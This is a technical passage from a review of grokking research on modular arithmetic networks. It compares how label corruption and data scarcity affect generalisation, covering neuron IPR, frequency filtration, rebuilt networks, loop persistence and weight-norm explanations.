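The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how close a neuron's weights are to a single wave. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies, each with a certain share of the total power (its squared size). The IPR is the sum of the squares of these shares. Doshi and colleagues write it as

IPR = (‖Ũ‖₄ / ‖Ũ‖₂)⁴ = Σ|Ũₖ|⁴ / (Σ|Ũₖ|²)²,

where Ũ is the Fourier transform of the weights. They calculate it separately for a neuron's three sets of weights and take the average.

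| Weights (p = 97) | Shares of the power | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| One cosine | two of 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Two cosines of equal size | four of 1/4 | 0.25 |
| All frequencies equally | 97 of 1/97 | 0.01 |

A single cosine has two shares because the full transform lists every wave twice, at f and at p − f. If each pair counts as one frequency, a pure cosine scores 1, the top of the range Doshi and colleagues give. Counting pairs this way changes the scale of the scores but hardly affects the ranking of neurons.

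### Removing neurons one at a time

Doshi and colleagues trained a network on half the table, with 35% of the labels replaced and no weight decay. It fit the wrong labels and still generalised. Its 500 neurons fell into two groups, periodic neurons with high IPR and others with low IPR. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the periodic neurons carry the rule and the others store the wrong labels. To test this, they removed neurons one by one from the trained network, in two different orders.

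When neurons were removed starting with the lowest IPR, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on the test set and the correctly labelled training examples stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of labels left unchanged. When neurons were removed starting with the highest IPR, the network lost its accuracy on the test set and the correctly labelled training examples but kept giving the wrong labels it had memorised. These experiments are stronger evidence than the existence of the two groups alone, because they show what the network loses without each group.

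With moderate weight decay, the same network gives the true answer for many of its mislabelled examples. Removing its high-IPR neurons made it fit the wrong labels better, which shows that the memorised answers were still present but the rule had a stronger effect on the output. With stronger weight decay, removing high-IPR neurons revealed very little memorisation, since few memorising neurons remained.

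In networks with little or no weight decay, low-IPR neurons also help to cancel the leftover terms in Gromov's formula. Removing them therefore has mixed effects on test loss even where test accuracy does not change, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score.

### Converting neurons or turning them down

Weight decay and dropout both raise the inverse participation ratio (IPR) across the whole population of neurons. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, the low-IPR group shrinks as either becomes stronger, and almost disappears once the network stops fitting the wrong labels. They describe this as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. However, their histograms compare separately trained networks, so they show that the mix of neurons changes but not whether individual neurons switch type.

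Redundancy likely explains the effect of dropout. A network with 500 neurons and 48 frequencies can have about ten neurons for each frequency, so switching off a few at random does little harm. If the network's memory of a wrong label depends on a particular combination of neurons, no others can take over when some of those are switched off.

Batch normalisation reduces the output of memorising neurons but leaves them in the network. It rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread across a batch of examples, then multiplies the result by a factor that the network learns for that neuron. Doshi and colleagues applied it after the squaring step in a network trained on 65% of the table with 20% of labels replaced. The IPR distribution looked much the same with and without it, and the low-IPR neurons, which memorise, remained even when the network ignored the wrong labels. But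 the learned factors rose strongly with IPR, so the low-IPR neurons were scaled down relative to the others.

Part of the benefit came from the small batch size. Doshi and colleagues trained this network on batches of 64 examples and found that smaller batches alone made networks less likely to fit wrong labels. Layer normalisation, a related method that rescales across the neurons for one example at a time, did not suppress the memorising neurons in the same way.

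The result also depends on the network's architecture. With two hidden layers of ReLU neurons, every network trained with batch normalisation both generalised and fitted the wrong labels. High IPR appeared mainly in the weights leading to the output, and the learned factors followed the IPR of those weights but not of the input weights. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the network kept fitting wrong labels because the low-IPR neurons connected to the input stayed active.

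### Keeping one frequency from each neuron

The picture of two separate groups becomes less tidy when more labels are wrong. Liu and Lu separated the rule from the exceptions inside each neuron, instead of sorting whole neurons. Their method, frequency filtration, uses a network that has finished training and does not train it any further:

1. Take one neuron's three lists of weights: for the first number, the second number and the answer.
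2. Apply a Fourier transform to the answer weights and find the frequency with the most power.
3. Keep only that frequency in the answer weights, and keep the same frequency in both lists of input weights.
4. Repeat for every neuron, then put the filtered weights back together as a network with the original output biases.
5. Build a second network from everything that the filter removed.

Filtered ReLU networks trained on half of the sums modulo 113 reached near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. Only about 1,280 training sums, 10% of the whole table, then had their true labels. The network built from the removed parts kept much of the ability to reproduce wrong labels but contributed little on the test set.

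The filter uses knowledge of the task by assuming that the rule consists of single waves, but it does not supply the answers, which depend on the phases in the trained weights. If the phases were unrelated, the useful term in Gromov's formula would cancel like the rest and accuracy would stay near chance. Liu and Lu measured the phases and found that φ₁ + φ₂ was close to φ₃ for addition. For subtraction, φ₁ − φ₂ was close to φ₃, as the corresponding formula requires. The match generally worsened as the share of wrong labels rose.

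In a second test, Liu and Lu kept the trained weights but replaced ReLU with squaring, or with a reversed ReLU that responds only to negative totals. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The memorized wrong labels therefore depended on the exact shape of ReLU much more than the rule did.

The filter also improved networks trained without wrong labels and squaring networks whose test accuracy had stopped rising with size. In a transformer, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final layer, which converts internal values into answer scores. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on the true training labels barely changed, at 98.1%. The gain in test accuracy was smaller than in the ReLU networks, and Liu and Lu call the evidence preliminary.

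### Why removing whole neurons does worse

Liu and Lu also tried to recover the rule by choosing whole neurons. They ranked the neurons, tested the top one, the top two and so on, and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation examples. One ranking used IPR, and the other used "neuron strength", the largest effect a neuron could have on any answer. Neuron strength does not assume that the rule is periodic. The two rankings performed similarly on addition. For multiplication, only strength was useful, because the waves do not appear when the numbers are in their ordinary order.

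Keeping only the best neurons improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but far less than filtering the full network did. Filtering only the best neurons was also worse than filtering all of them, so the rejected neurons must have contained part of the rule.

As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose one frequency holds 60% of the power in a neuron's weights and the remaining 40% is spread evenly over the other frequencies. The neuron's IPR is about 0.18, well below the 0.5 of a pure cosine. Keeping or removing the whole neuron keeps or loses both parts together, whereas the filter keeps the 60% that supports the rule and removes the 40% that may store exceptions.

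This limits how far Doshi and colleagues' two groups of neurons can be generalised, but does not contradict their pruning results. They used squaring neurons, squared error and 35% label corruption, while Liu and Lu used ReLU neurons, cross-entropy and up to 80%. Liu and Lu's networks also kept some separation between neurons. In wide enough networks, the neurons that gave the best test accuracy did not overlap with the smallest set that could reproduce the wrong labels. As noise increased, fewer neurons had a high IPR and the group that generalised best became smaller.

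The filter separates the weights exactly but the network's computation only approximately. Because ReLU is not linear, the outputs of the filtered network and the network made of the removed parts do not add up to the original network's output.

### Square waves in ReLU networks

Swaroop's March 2026 study examined the shape of the weights in ReLU networks that generalise poorly when labels are wrong. With correct labels, the input weights looked more like square waves than cosines. They stayed close to 0.45 or −0.45 and took intermediate values only where the sign changed. The output weights did not form square waves, but their main phases still satisfied φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Of the 256 neurons, 212 were strongly periodic and 37 were not, and switching off every neuron outside the periodic group lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

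Swaroop then measured each neuron's main frequency and phases and built a new network from perfect waves with those values, using square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. The table shows its accuracy on unseen sums for weights from the end of training and from when training accuracy reached 99%.

| Wrong labels | Trained network | Rebuilt from final weights | Rebuilt from weights at memorisation |
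|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| 5% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 56.6% | 99.5% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 97.8% | 75.7% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 65.0% |

The trained networks themselves scored about 0.1% or less on unseen sums when they had just memorised the training data. The table appears to show only one network at each noise level, but these networks seem typical because their final accuracies, in the second column, are close to the 15-seed averages given earlier.

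With 30% of labels wrong, only seven neurons met Swaroop's standard for strong periodicity. Those seven could not produce 95.5% accuracy alone, so most of the information must have come from neurons that looked only weakly periodic. This agrees with Liu and Lu's finding that the rule is spread across the network. The exact shape of the waves matters less than their phases. When cosines replaced the input weights too, the network rebuilt from the same weights still scored 94.1%.

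Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network has already largely learned while memorising, rather than discovering a new one. The rebuilt networks support a narrower claim, that the weights at memorisation contain enough information for a researcher who knows about waves to reconstruct the rule. Rebuilding itself does much of the sharpening, because it keeps only one frequency in each neuron. Swaroop's formulas also give all the waves the same height, although the abstract mentions measured amplitudes. A neuron that barely affected the trained network can therefore have as much effect in the rebuilt one as any other neuron.

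High accuracy after filtering or rebuilding does not mean that each neuron has learned its part of the rule well, because many weak contributions can add up to a strong result. Suppose a network has 4,097 squaring neurons, close to the width of Liu and Lu's largest, and their phases match so loosely that the useful term has only a tenth of its full strength. By the rough calculation above, that term would still be about 205, compared with typical leftovers of 64.

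Gromov reports that the weights have no periodic structure when the network first overfits, which appears to conflict with Swaroop's result. Gromov may have missed a faint wave, which can be invisible in a plot of one neuron's weights but useful when hundreds of neurons are combined. Alternatively, the structure may form earlier in Swaroop's network, which differs from Gromov's in activation function, training method and amount of data. Nanda and colleagues' transformers fit the view that the structure comes first, because their circles grew gradually before test accuracy rose.

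### What is known about networks with less data

None of these studies of IPR, filtering or weight shape reports what happens inside a network trained on correct labels below the critical data size. The most direct measurements come from Liu and colleagues' simplified network for adding the numbers 0 to 9. They scored its embeddings by the share of all possible parallelograms that were present. These parallelograms are expected when the numbers are evenly spaced along a line. Random embeddings score about 0 and a perfect line scores 1. The sharp change described earlier, at about 40% of the sums, was in the number of steps needed for this score to pass 0.95.

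Liu and colleagues also used how the embeddings were arranged to predict which sums the network could answer. The predicted accuracy closely matched the measured accuracy across different amounts of training data. So in this small network, poor generalisation with little data coincided with incomplete structure in the embeddings. If the network had learned a good arrangement but another part of it had masked that arrangement, as happens with wrong labels, the predicted accuracy would have been higher than the measured accuracy.

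This may not carry over to modular addition, where networks fail even with far more equations than they should need to determine the pattern. Gromov describes such failures only in general terms, saying that training loss levels off, test loss never falls from its peak, and the network keeps a memorising solution.

Just above the critical size, networks appear to form the same structure, but later. Tang and colleagues trained transformers on 20%, 25% and 30% of the sums modulo 197. With 20%, the networks generalised after about 35,000 to 45,000 steps, roughly twice as long as with 30%. Their measure of circular structure in the embeddings, explained below, rose at the corresponding time in each case and settled in the same range. All of these networks generalised, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside networks that fail to.

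It is also unclear what a partial solution looks like inside the network. Varma and colleagues trained a network that stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs. It may have had too few periodic neurons, poorly matched phases, or a good version of the rule that memorised answers were overriding. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Swaroop's hand-built cosine networks scored 37% with 64 neurons and 59% with 96, although every neuron followed the right pattern exactly. Applying Liu and Lu's filter to networks stuck at partial accuracy would show whether they contain more of the rule than their accuracy reflects.

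### Measuring loops

Two studies from 2026 used persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points, to look for circular structure. The method links every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Loops appear as neighbours become linked, and vanish when links across the middle fill them in. A loop's persistence is the distance at which it vanishes minus the distance at which it appears. For 12 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at 0.52 and vanishes at 1.73, so its persistence is 1.21. Loops in a shapeless cloud of points usually vanish soon after they appear.

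Tang and colleagues applied this to the embeddings of the numbers, after centring and rescaling them. In transformers trained modulo 197, the persistence of the longest-lived loop stayed at about 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when they generalised. In a network with three hidden layers and no attention, it rose from 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35. This rise would be expected if the numbers were settling onto circles, and the researchers could measure it without looking for particular frequencies.

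With shuffled labels, the longest loop in the transformer's embeddings tracked test accuracy if the network grokked. Their rank correlation over training was between 0.69 and 0.80 with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but 0.08 with 20%, when the network did not generalise in time. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the loops reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. But the correlation is bound to be weak when test accuracy hardly changes, so the low figure alone does not show that the weights contain no rule. Swaroop's rebuilt networks suggest that much of the rule can be present when almost all the answers are wrong.

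The result was less clear for the network without attention. In its third hidden layer, the correlation was 0.73 with 10% of the labels shuffled, 0.62 with 20% and 0.56 with 50%. It disappeared only when all the labels were shuffled.

In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the matching changes in the loops, and in the other network the two changed at about the same time, so loops are not an early sign of grokking either. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first learns to give the right answers and then reorganises its embeddings. Alternatively, loops may become measurable only once the waves are strong enough to stand out from the rest of the weights.

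Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, found a change in the opposite direction. They trained two-layer transformers on correct labels only, using addition and multiplication modulo 97 and modulo 113, with three seeds for each of the four tasks. For each of the 12 runs, they compared total loop persistence before generalisation, when test accuracy was below 50%, and after it, when test accuracy was at least 90%. Training accuracy was at least 99% at both stages. Persistence fell in ten runs, by between 7.4 and 90.1, and rose in the other two, by 3.7 and 4.5. The average change was a fall of 35.2. Both increases were modulo 113, in one of the three addition runs and one of the three multiplication runs.

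Tang and colleagues used the embeddings of the numbers as points, whereas Sun and colleagues used the network's internal values for 300 test equations and added up the persistence of every loop. The embeddings can form a circle while the internal values for equations with the same answer form tight clusters, and this clustering could reduce the total persistence.

Sun and colleagues also did not rescale the points in these runs. Halving every internal value halves the total persistence without changing the shape, so a network whose values shrink during training would show a fall even if its loops kept the same shape. They state that the pattern has not been shown to hold after rescaling. Until someone repeats the 12 runs with rescaled points, neither the ten falls nor the two rises can be taken as a change in shape.

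## Does corruption end grokking more abruptly than scarcity does?

Published results do not show that wrong labels end grokking more abruptly than missing examples do. In the most detailed measurements, test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are wrong, whereas a network trained on fewer examples usually either learns the rule or fails. Wrong labels seem to delay generalisation more than losing the same number of correct ones would.

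The claim that scarcity ends grokking gradually and corruption ends it abruptly could refer to how long generalisation takes, the network's final accuracy, or how much of the rule its weights contain. These can change at very different rates in the same network.

### Time, accuracy and structure

Generalisation time rises continuously both as training data shrinks and as label noise grows. Nanda and colleagues found that training loss fell below one millionth almost immediately at every data fraction, but test loss took longer to reach that level when the network trained on fewer sums. Singavarapu's average generalisation times rose slowly up to 5% label noise and steeply after that. *Analyzing Grokking Dynamics in the Presence of Noise (ξ)* (Tchoutzine, 2025) describes a similar curve for a network of squaring neurons. The network fitted the correct labels after about 100 steps at both ξ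 = 0.20 and ξ = 0.35, but its generalisation time climbed quickly once ξ passed 0.2. This is an unpublished student project, so it is only weak additional evidence.

At the rate in Singavarapu's fitted formula, a network that generalises after 90% of its training budget would run out of training time first if label noise rose by one percentage point. A smooth increase in the time needed to generalise can therefore look like a sudden failure.

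*To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to numerical targets while a penalty keeps the weights small. Adding random errors to the targets hardly changed the grokking time. The paper's lower bound on that time is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the strength of the penalty, so the delay probably comes from shrinking starting weights that the training examples don't affect. Errors in the targets don't affect those weights either. But these were small errors in a number, not answers that contradict a rule, so the result is weak evidence about modular arithmetic.

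A small cut in training data can sharply reduce final accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' transformers generalised with 2,000 sums but stayed below 50% on the test set with 1,500, a difference of only 4% of the table. Wrong labels reduced accuracy about as steeply per true label lost, although the networks and the primes differed. Accuracy in Swaroop's networks fell from 92.7% with 5% of labels wrong to 5% with 20% of labels wrong. Those networks trained on 30% of the table, so the extra wrong labels replaced true ones in only 4.5% of it.

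Averages can also hide what single networks do. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) therefore measures how often a transformer of about 12,000 parameters groks across many seeds. An average accuracy of 55% could mean that about half the networks succeeded and the rest failed, in which case the standard deviation would be about 50 percentage points. In Swaroop's 15 networks with 10% of labels wrong, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, so nearly every network got about half its answers right.

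Scarcity seldom leaves networks in this state permanently. Varma and colleagues expected many of their semi-grokking runs to generalise fully with more training. Swaroop's networks had not improved for 50,000 steps, which suggests that the state is lasting but does not prove it, because a plateau near the critical data size can last for millions of epochs.

Accuracy is probably partial because memorised exceptions disturb answers elsewhere in the table, so each additional wrong label makes the network get a few more unseen sums wrong. Liu and Lu found that their transformer's test accuracy rose when they removed the frequencies that helped to store the exceptions, which is consistent with this explanation.

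As label noise increases, the network's internal structure weakens much more slowly than its accuracy. With 30% of labels wrong, Swaroop's rebuilt networks still averaged 95.8% accuracy over 15 seeds, while the original networks had fallen to 0.4%. The neurons that stayed strongly periodic kept the correct relation between their phases almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.996 at every noise level. Swaroop also applied the rebuilding procedure to random weights and concluded that the procedure alone does not produce the accuracy.

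So a network's performance can collapse abruptly even as its internal representation of the rule fades gradually. It is unknown whether the same is true of scarcity, because these measurements are lacking below the critical data size.

### A fair comparison

Replacing a label removes a true answer and adds a false one, so comparing a noisy run with a clean run of the same size mixes the effect of scarcity with the effect of the errors. Holding the clean fraction fixed separates the two effects.

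With p = 97, α = 0.5 and ξ = 0.35, the training set contains about 3,060 of the 9,409 equations with their true label and about 1,650 with a replaced one. The matching control run uses only correct labels, at a data fraction of about 0.325. If the noisy network generalises later or less well than the control, the wrong labels themselves are responsible.

Ideally, both networks would train on the same 3,060 true equations, start from the same weights and be tested on equations that neither has seen. Even then, the true labels would have less influence in the noisy run. If the loss is averaged over the training set, they carry only 65% of the weight. With a fixed batch size, the noisy network also needs about 50% more steps for one pass through its data, so the two runs are worth comparing in both steps and epochs.

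Other papers' experiments that vary the amount of training data without label noise are poor substitutes for a matched control. *Exploring Grokking* (2024), for example, compares training data fractions from 15% to 90% on arithmetic modulo 97, but its steps of 15 percentage points are too coarse to locate a threshold.

### What existing experiments show

Three sets of experiments vary both the amount of data and the number of wrong labels, but none reports results at equal clean fraction.

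Doshi and colleagues' phase diagrams come closest. Their grid includes runs with no wrong labels at every data fraction, so some runs with wrong labels can be paired with clean runs that have exactly as many true labels. For example, α = 0.5 with ξ = 0.4 has the same clean fraction as α = 0.3 with ξ = 0. If only the number of true labels mattered, the boundary between generalising and only memorising would follow a curve along which α(1 − ξ) is constant. A boundary at lower values of ξ than this curve would show that wrong labels do harm beyond reducing the number of true ones.

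Doshi and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of networks with more data to the larger number of correct examples, which broadly fits the curve. They published the phases as coloured grids without listing the boundary, but checking its shape would take little effort or computing time, because they released their code and the main diagrams took only 72 hours on one graphics card.

In their example training curves, with ξ = 0.3 and batches of 64 examples, a network without normalisation generalised at α = 0.4 while still fitting the wrong labels. The clean fraction there was just 0.28. The network ignored some of the wrong labels at α = 0.5 and all of them at α = 0.8.

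Liu and Lu trained networks on 40%, 50% and 60% of the table and tested each one on a separate 30%, which makes the test scores easier to compare. Half the table with a fifth of the labels wrong has as many correct labels as the clean run at 40%. Liu and Lu do not compare these two runs, and they have no clean control for their noisiest runs, because they chose the fractions to study network width.

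The missing control matters most for internal structure. Liu and Lu recovered the rule from networks trained with 80% wrong labels, when the training set contained only about 1,280 true sums. Zhu and colleagues' transformers failed with 1,500 sums, all correct. The rule may therefore form inside networks even when the training set is well below the usual critical size, with or without wrong labels, and stay hidden in both cases. Applying Liu and Lu's filter to a network trained on 10% of the table with correct labels would test this.

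Power and colleagues' outlier experiment also provides a rough test of whether a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. Replacing 1,000 answers removes the true labels from 7% of the S5 table, or about 11% of a table modulo 97. If wrong and missing labels did equal harm, the curve of success against data fraction would shift to the right by that amount. They report that up to 1,000 outliers had little effect, so there is no sign of extra harm at that level.

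### Two comparisons that suggest an extra cost

Tang and colleagues' experiments with transformers provide the closest published comparison. A transformer trained on 30% of the table with 20% of those labels shuffled, which left about 24% of the table correctly labelled, did not generalise within 60,000 steps. The same kind of transformer trained on only 20% of the table, with every label correct, generalised after 35,000 to 45,000 steps, even though it had fewer correct labels.

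This comparison is weaker than the step counts suggest. Tang and colleagues give those times for p = 197 but do not state the modulus for the shuffling test. If it was also 197, the noisy network made about 2,640 passes through its training set in 60,000 steps. The clean network, which had a smaller training set, generalised after 2,300 to 3,000 passes. The noisy run would therefore have ended after about as many passes as the clean network needed to generalise.

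A control at α = 0.24 would have been faster than the one at 0.20. Interpolating between Tang and colleagues' clean runs suggests it would have taken about 29,000 steps, or 1,600 epochs. The wrong labels therefore seem to have lengthened training by a factor of at least 1.7 in epochs and 2.1 in steps. This is evidence that wrong labels slow grokking, but not that they end it abruptly. Tang and colleagues describe the deterioration with increasing corruption as progressive.

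Singavarapu's results point to a larger cost. At α = 0.4 and ξ = 0.15, the clean fraction is 0.34, and the average generalisation time was 21 times as long as with correct labels. Removing the same 6% of the table should have cost much less:

| Estimate of the slowdown from α = 0.40 to 0.34 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Golwala's transformer, over the longer drop from 0.4 to 0.3 | about 1.3 |
| The power law fitted to addition and division | 1.4 |
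| The steepest rate Power and colleagues measured on S5, in epochs | about 13 |
| Singavarapu's measured slowdown with 15% wrong labels | 21 |

Even the S5 rate, which applies only close to the critical size, does not explain the whole delay. These estimates come from other networks, so confirming the result still requires a clean run at α = 0.34 with Singavarapu's settings. The extra delay also varies with those settings. When Singavarapu doubled the weight decay, 10% wrong labels made generalisation take 1.8 times as long, whereas the power law predicts about 1.2 times as long for removing the same true labels.

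### What a simple cost argument predicts

Varma and colleagues explain the critical data size by comparing the weight that the rule needs with the weight that memorising needs. They did not apply this to wrong labels, but a simplified extension is easy to write down. Suppose the table has N cells, the rule needs a total weight of R, and each memorised example needs a further weight of m, whether its label is true or false. A network that fits every training label then has two options:

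- memorise everything, at a cost of mαN
- learn the rule and memorise only the exceptions, at a cost of R + mξαN.

The second is cheaper when

α(1 − ξ) > R/(mN).

When ξ is zero, the left-hand side is α, so the right-hand side is the critical data fraction for correct labels. The limit on the clean fraction would therefore be the same whether labels are wrong or examples are missing.

With the invented figures used earlier, the rule takes 100 units and each memorised example takes 0.1, so the critical size is 1,000 examples. Suppose the training set has 2,000 examples and 800 of them are wrong. Memorising everything takes 200 units, while learning the rule and memorising the exceptions takes 180. With 1,200 wrong labels, the rule and its exceptions take 220 units, so memorising everything takes less. The two totals are equal at 1,000 wrong labels, when the number of correct labels has fallen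 to the critical size.

The next table applies the formula to a critical fraction of 0.25. The last column assumes that an exception counts twice as much as an ordinary memorised example.

| Data fraction (α) | Highest ξ, equal cost | Highest ξ, double cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

When they remove the same number of true labels, corruption and scarcity end grokking equally abruptly. Corruption would even look more gradual on a graph, because at α = 0.5, raising ξ by ten percentage points removes true labels from only 5% of the table.

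However, exceptions may well be harder to store than ordinary examples. To memorise an ordinary example, the network only has to score one answer above the rest. To store an exception alongside the rule, it also has to outweigh the score the rule gives to the true answer. Doshi and colleagues' networks showed this competition, giving high scores to both the true answer and the supplied label on the same example. But the table's doubled figure for exceptions is probably too high for their network, which generalised at α = 0.5 and ξ = 0.35 while fitting the wrong labels. Under the doubled figure, that would require a critical fraction below 0.15.

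*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that ordinary multilayer networks, studied outside the grokking setting, learned the rule first and overrode it with memorised exceptions later. After five epochs with 20% of labels wrong, the networks gave the true answer for 96% of the mislabelled examples and the supplied label for no more than 3%. After 200 epochs, they had memorised between 96% and 98% of the wrong labels across the noise levels tested. In a grokking run, the network usually memorises the exceptions before it learns the rule. As the rule grows stronger, the network must also strengthen the memorised exceptions to keep fitting them.

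The argument can also overstate the harm, because it assumes that the network must fit every label. If weight decay is strong enough that the network ignores the wrong labels, the network does not have to store them and may tolerate more of them than the table indicates.

Another weakness is the assumption that storing one exception leaves the network's other answers unchanged. In Swaroop's networks, the rule was still present in the weights when test accuracy collapsed. It should have disappeared if memorising had simply become more efficient than the rule, so interference between the rule and the exceptions explains those failures better than a switch from the rule to memorisation.

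### Why studies report different limits

The highest share of wrong labels that the networks tolerated ranges from 5% to 40% in the experiments below, or up to 80% if recovering the rule from inside the network counts as tolerance. The table gives weight decay as the percentage by which each training step shrinks the weights.

| Study | Network and loss | α | Shrinkage per step | Training budget | Highest ξ that worked | Lowest ξ that failed |
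|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | 0.3 | 0.03% | 60,000 steps | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Swaroop | 256 ReLU neurons, cross-entropy | 0.3 | 0.1% | Up to 500,000 steps | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Singavarapu | Three layers of 512 ReLU neurons, cross-entropy | 0.4 | Up to 0.5% | 50,000 epochs | 0.15, the highest tested | – |
| Doshi and colleagues | 500 squaring neurons, squared error | 0.5 | 0 to 15% | 2,000 steps | At least 0.35 | – |
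| Tchoutzine | Squaring neurons | Not given | Not given | Not given | About 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Liu and Lu | Up to 4,097 ReLU neurons, cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.01% | 200,000 epochs | 0.80, after filtering | – |

For Swaroop, "worked" means a test accuracy of at least 90%, the threshold Doshi and colleagues use. A threshold of 50% would raise Swaroop's limit to 10%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the data fraction. The networks that failed at low noise were trained on only 30% of the table, so even a small share of wrong labels left them with few correct ones. Tang and colleagues' transformers succeeded at a clean fraction of 0.27 and failed at 0.24. Swaroop's networks did well at 0.285 and poorly at 0.27, and Doshi and colleagues' small-batch network succeeded at 0.28. These clean fractions are much closer together than the corresponding values of ξ, which range from 0.05 to 0.30. But they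 are close partly because any network trained with α = 0.3 and little noise has a clean fraction just below 0.3.

The budget probably explains part of Tang and colleagues' low limit but not Swaroop's, which is more likely due to the loss function and the activation function. How the labels were corrupted matters little here, because with p = 197 a shuffled label stays correct by chance only about once in 200 cases.

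Weight decay can determine whether a network learns the rule at all. Wang and colleagues argue that periodic features appear only when weight decay exceeds a threshold. Consistent with this, their network scored 0% on the test set without weight decay, even though 72% of all the table's entries were in the training set with their true labels. However, Doshi and colleagues' squaring network generalised without any weight decay.

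## Do the same effects appear outside modular arithmetic?

Smaller training sets can also delay generalisation on images, text and molecules, but in the main experiments this happened only when the networks started with unusually large weights. There is less evidence on wrong labels. Researchers have proved that a network can fit wrong labels first and generalise later, but they haven't proved that more wrong labels lengthen the delay, as happens in modular addition.

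Outside arithmetic, researchers usually cannot list every possible question. The data fraction then has no meaning, so they count training examples instead.

### Starting with large weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking in terms of the weight norm, w, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For each of several norms, they held a network at that norm, trained it to the lowest training loss it could reach, and recorded its training and test loss.

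Training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the examples, and flat and close to zero above that. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm, w_c. A network whose weight norm is much larger than w_c can therefore fit its training set and still do badly on the test set.

If a network starts with such large weights, it soon fits its examples, which then hardly change the weights any further. Weight decay of strength γ slowly shrinks the norm from its starting value w₀, and the norm reaches w_c after a time of about

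ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Time here means steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the weights start at twice the best size and the learning rate is 0.0003, the formula gives about 77,000 steps for a weight decay of 0.03 and 2,300 for a weight decay of 1.

The three researchers checked this by training a small network to imitate another from 100 examples. When the weights started at twice their usual size, the time to fit the examples did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Without weight decay the network did not generalise. Networks that started at half the usual size generalised quickly at every setting.

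They then produced delays in three ordinary machine-learning tasks by using small training sets and enlarging the starting weights.

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | Enlarged | Fitted quickly, with test accuracy rising much later |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 times the usual size | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
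| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 times the usual size | Test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

With the usual starting weights, the review and molecule networks showed no grokking.

More data widens the range of weight norms at which a network generalises well. With the full set of reviews, training and test loss had similar U shapes, so there was no range of norms where the network could fit the training data while generalising poorly. Large starting weights therefore cause little or no delay in generalisation when data are plentiful. On MNIST, generalisation time rose rapidly as the training set shrank towards a critical size, much as it does in modular arithmetic.

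Modular arithmetic networks grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark suggest that this is because the best weight norm changes during training. Until the network has arranged the numbers usefully, it has to tell apart roughly p² examples (9,409 for p = 97), which takes large weights. Afterwards it has to tell apart only about p cases, and the same weights are too large. When the researchers kept the norm small throughout training, grokking almost disappeared.

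The MNIST result may have a different cause. *Two Speeds of Learning* points out that the network's final test accuracy was only about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, an older classification method. If the support vector machine was trained on the full training set, part of that gap comes from the network having fewer images.

Better evidence comes from the network's internal values. At several stages of training, the researchers fitted a new final layer to these values and measured how well it recognised MNIST digits. Its accuracy fell before the delayed rise in test accuracy, so the internal values were becoming less useful. In modular addition, permutations and a third artificial task, a related measure improved gradually instead, with roughly 5% to 50% of its total improvement on test examples coming before test accuracy began to rise. The MNIST network seems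 to have been recovering from a bad start, whereas the arithmetic networks were slowly learning the rule.

### A delay that can be calculated

Ridge regression, the weighted sum with weight decay described earlier, is simple enough to analyse exactly. *To Grok Grokking* studies it when the model has more weights than training examples.

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, whose inputs are 1 and 0. Training quickly corrects the first weight. The second has no effect on the example, so it keeps its random starting value until weight decay shrinks it. Until then, the model gives wrong answers whenever the second input is not 0. With n examples and m weights, the training data cannot correct m − n independent combinations of weights.

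The paper gives limits on both times for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Let η be the learning rate, λ the weight decay and ε the loss that counts as success. With starting weights of variance 1, the model fits its training set after at most

n × ln(14m/ε) / (2ηs)

steps, and does not generalise before step

ln((m − n)/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ).

Here s measures how well the data determine the least constrained combination of weights that they affect. For large models, s is close to (1 − √(n/m))², or 0.47 when n = 100 and m = 1,000. The first row below uses the paper's default settings, with η = 1 and ε = 0.01, and each of the other rows changes one setting.

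| Examples (n) | Weight decay (λ) | Fits by step | Does not generalise before step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 1,500 | 24,000 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 590 | 12,200 |
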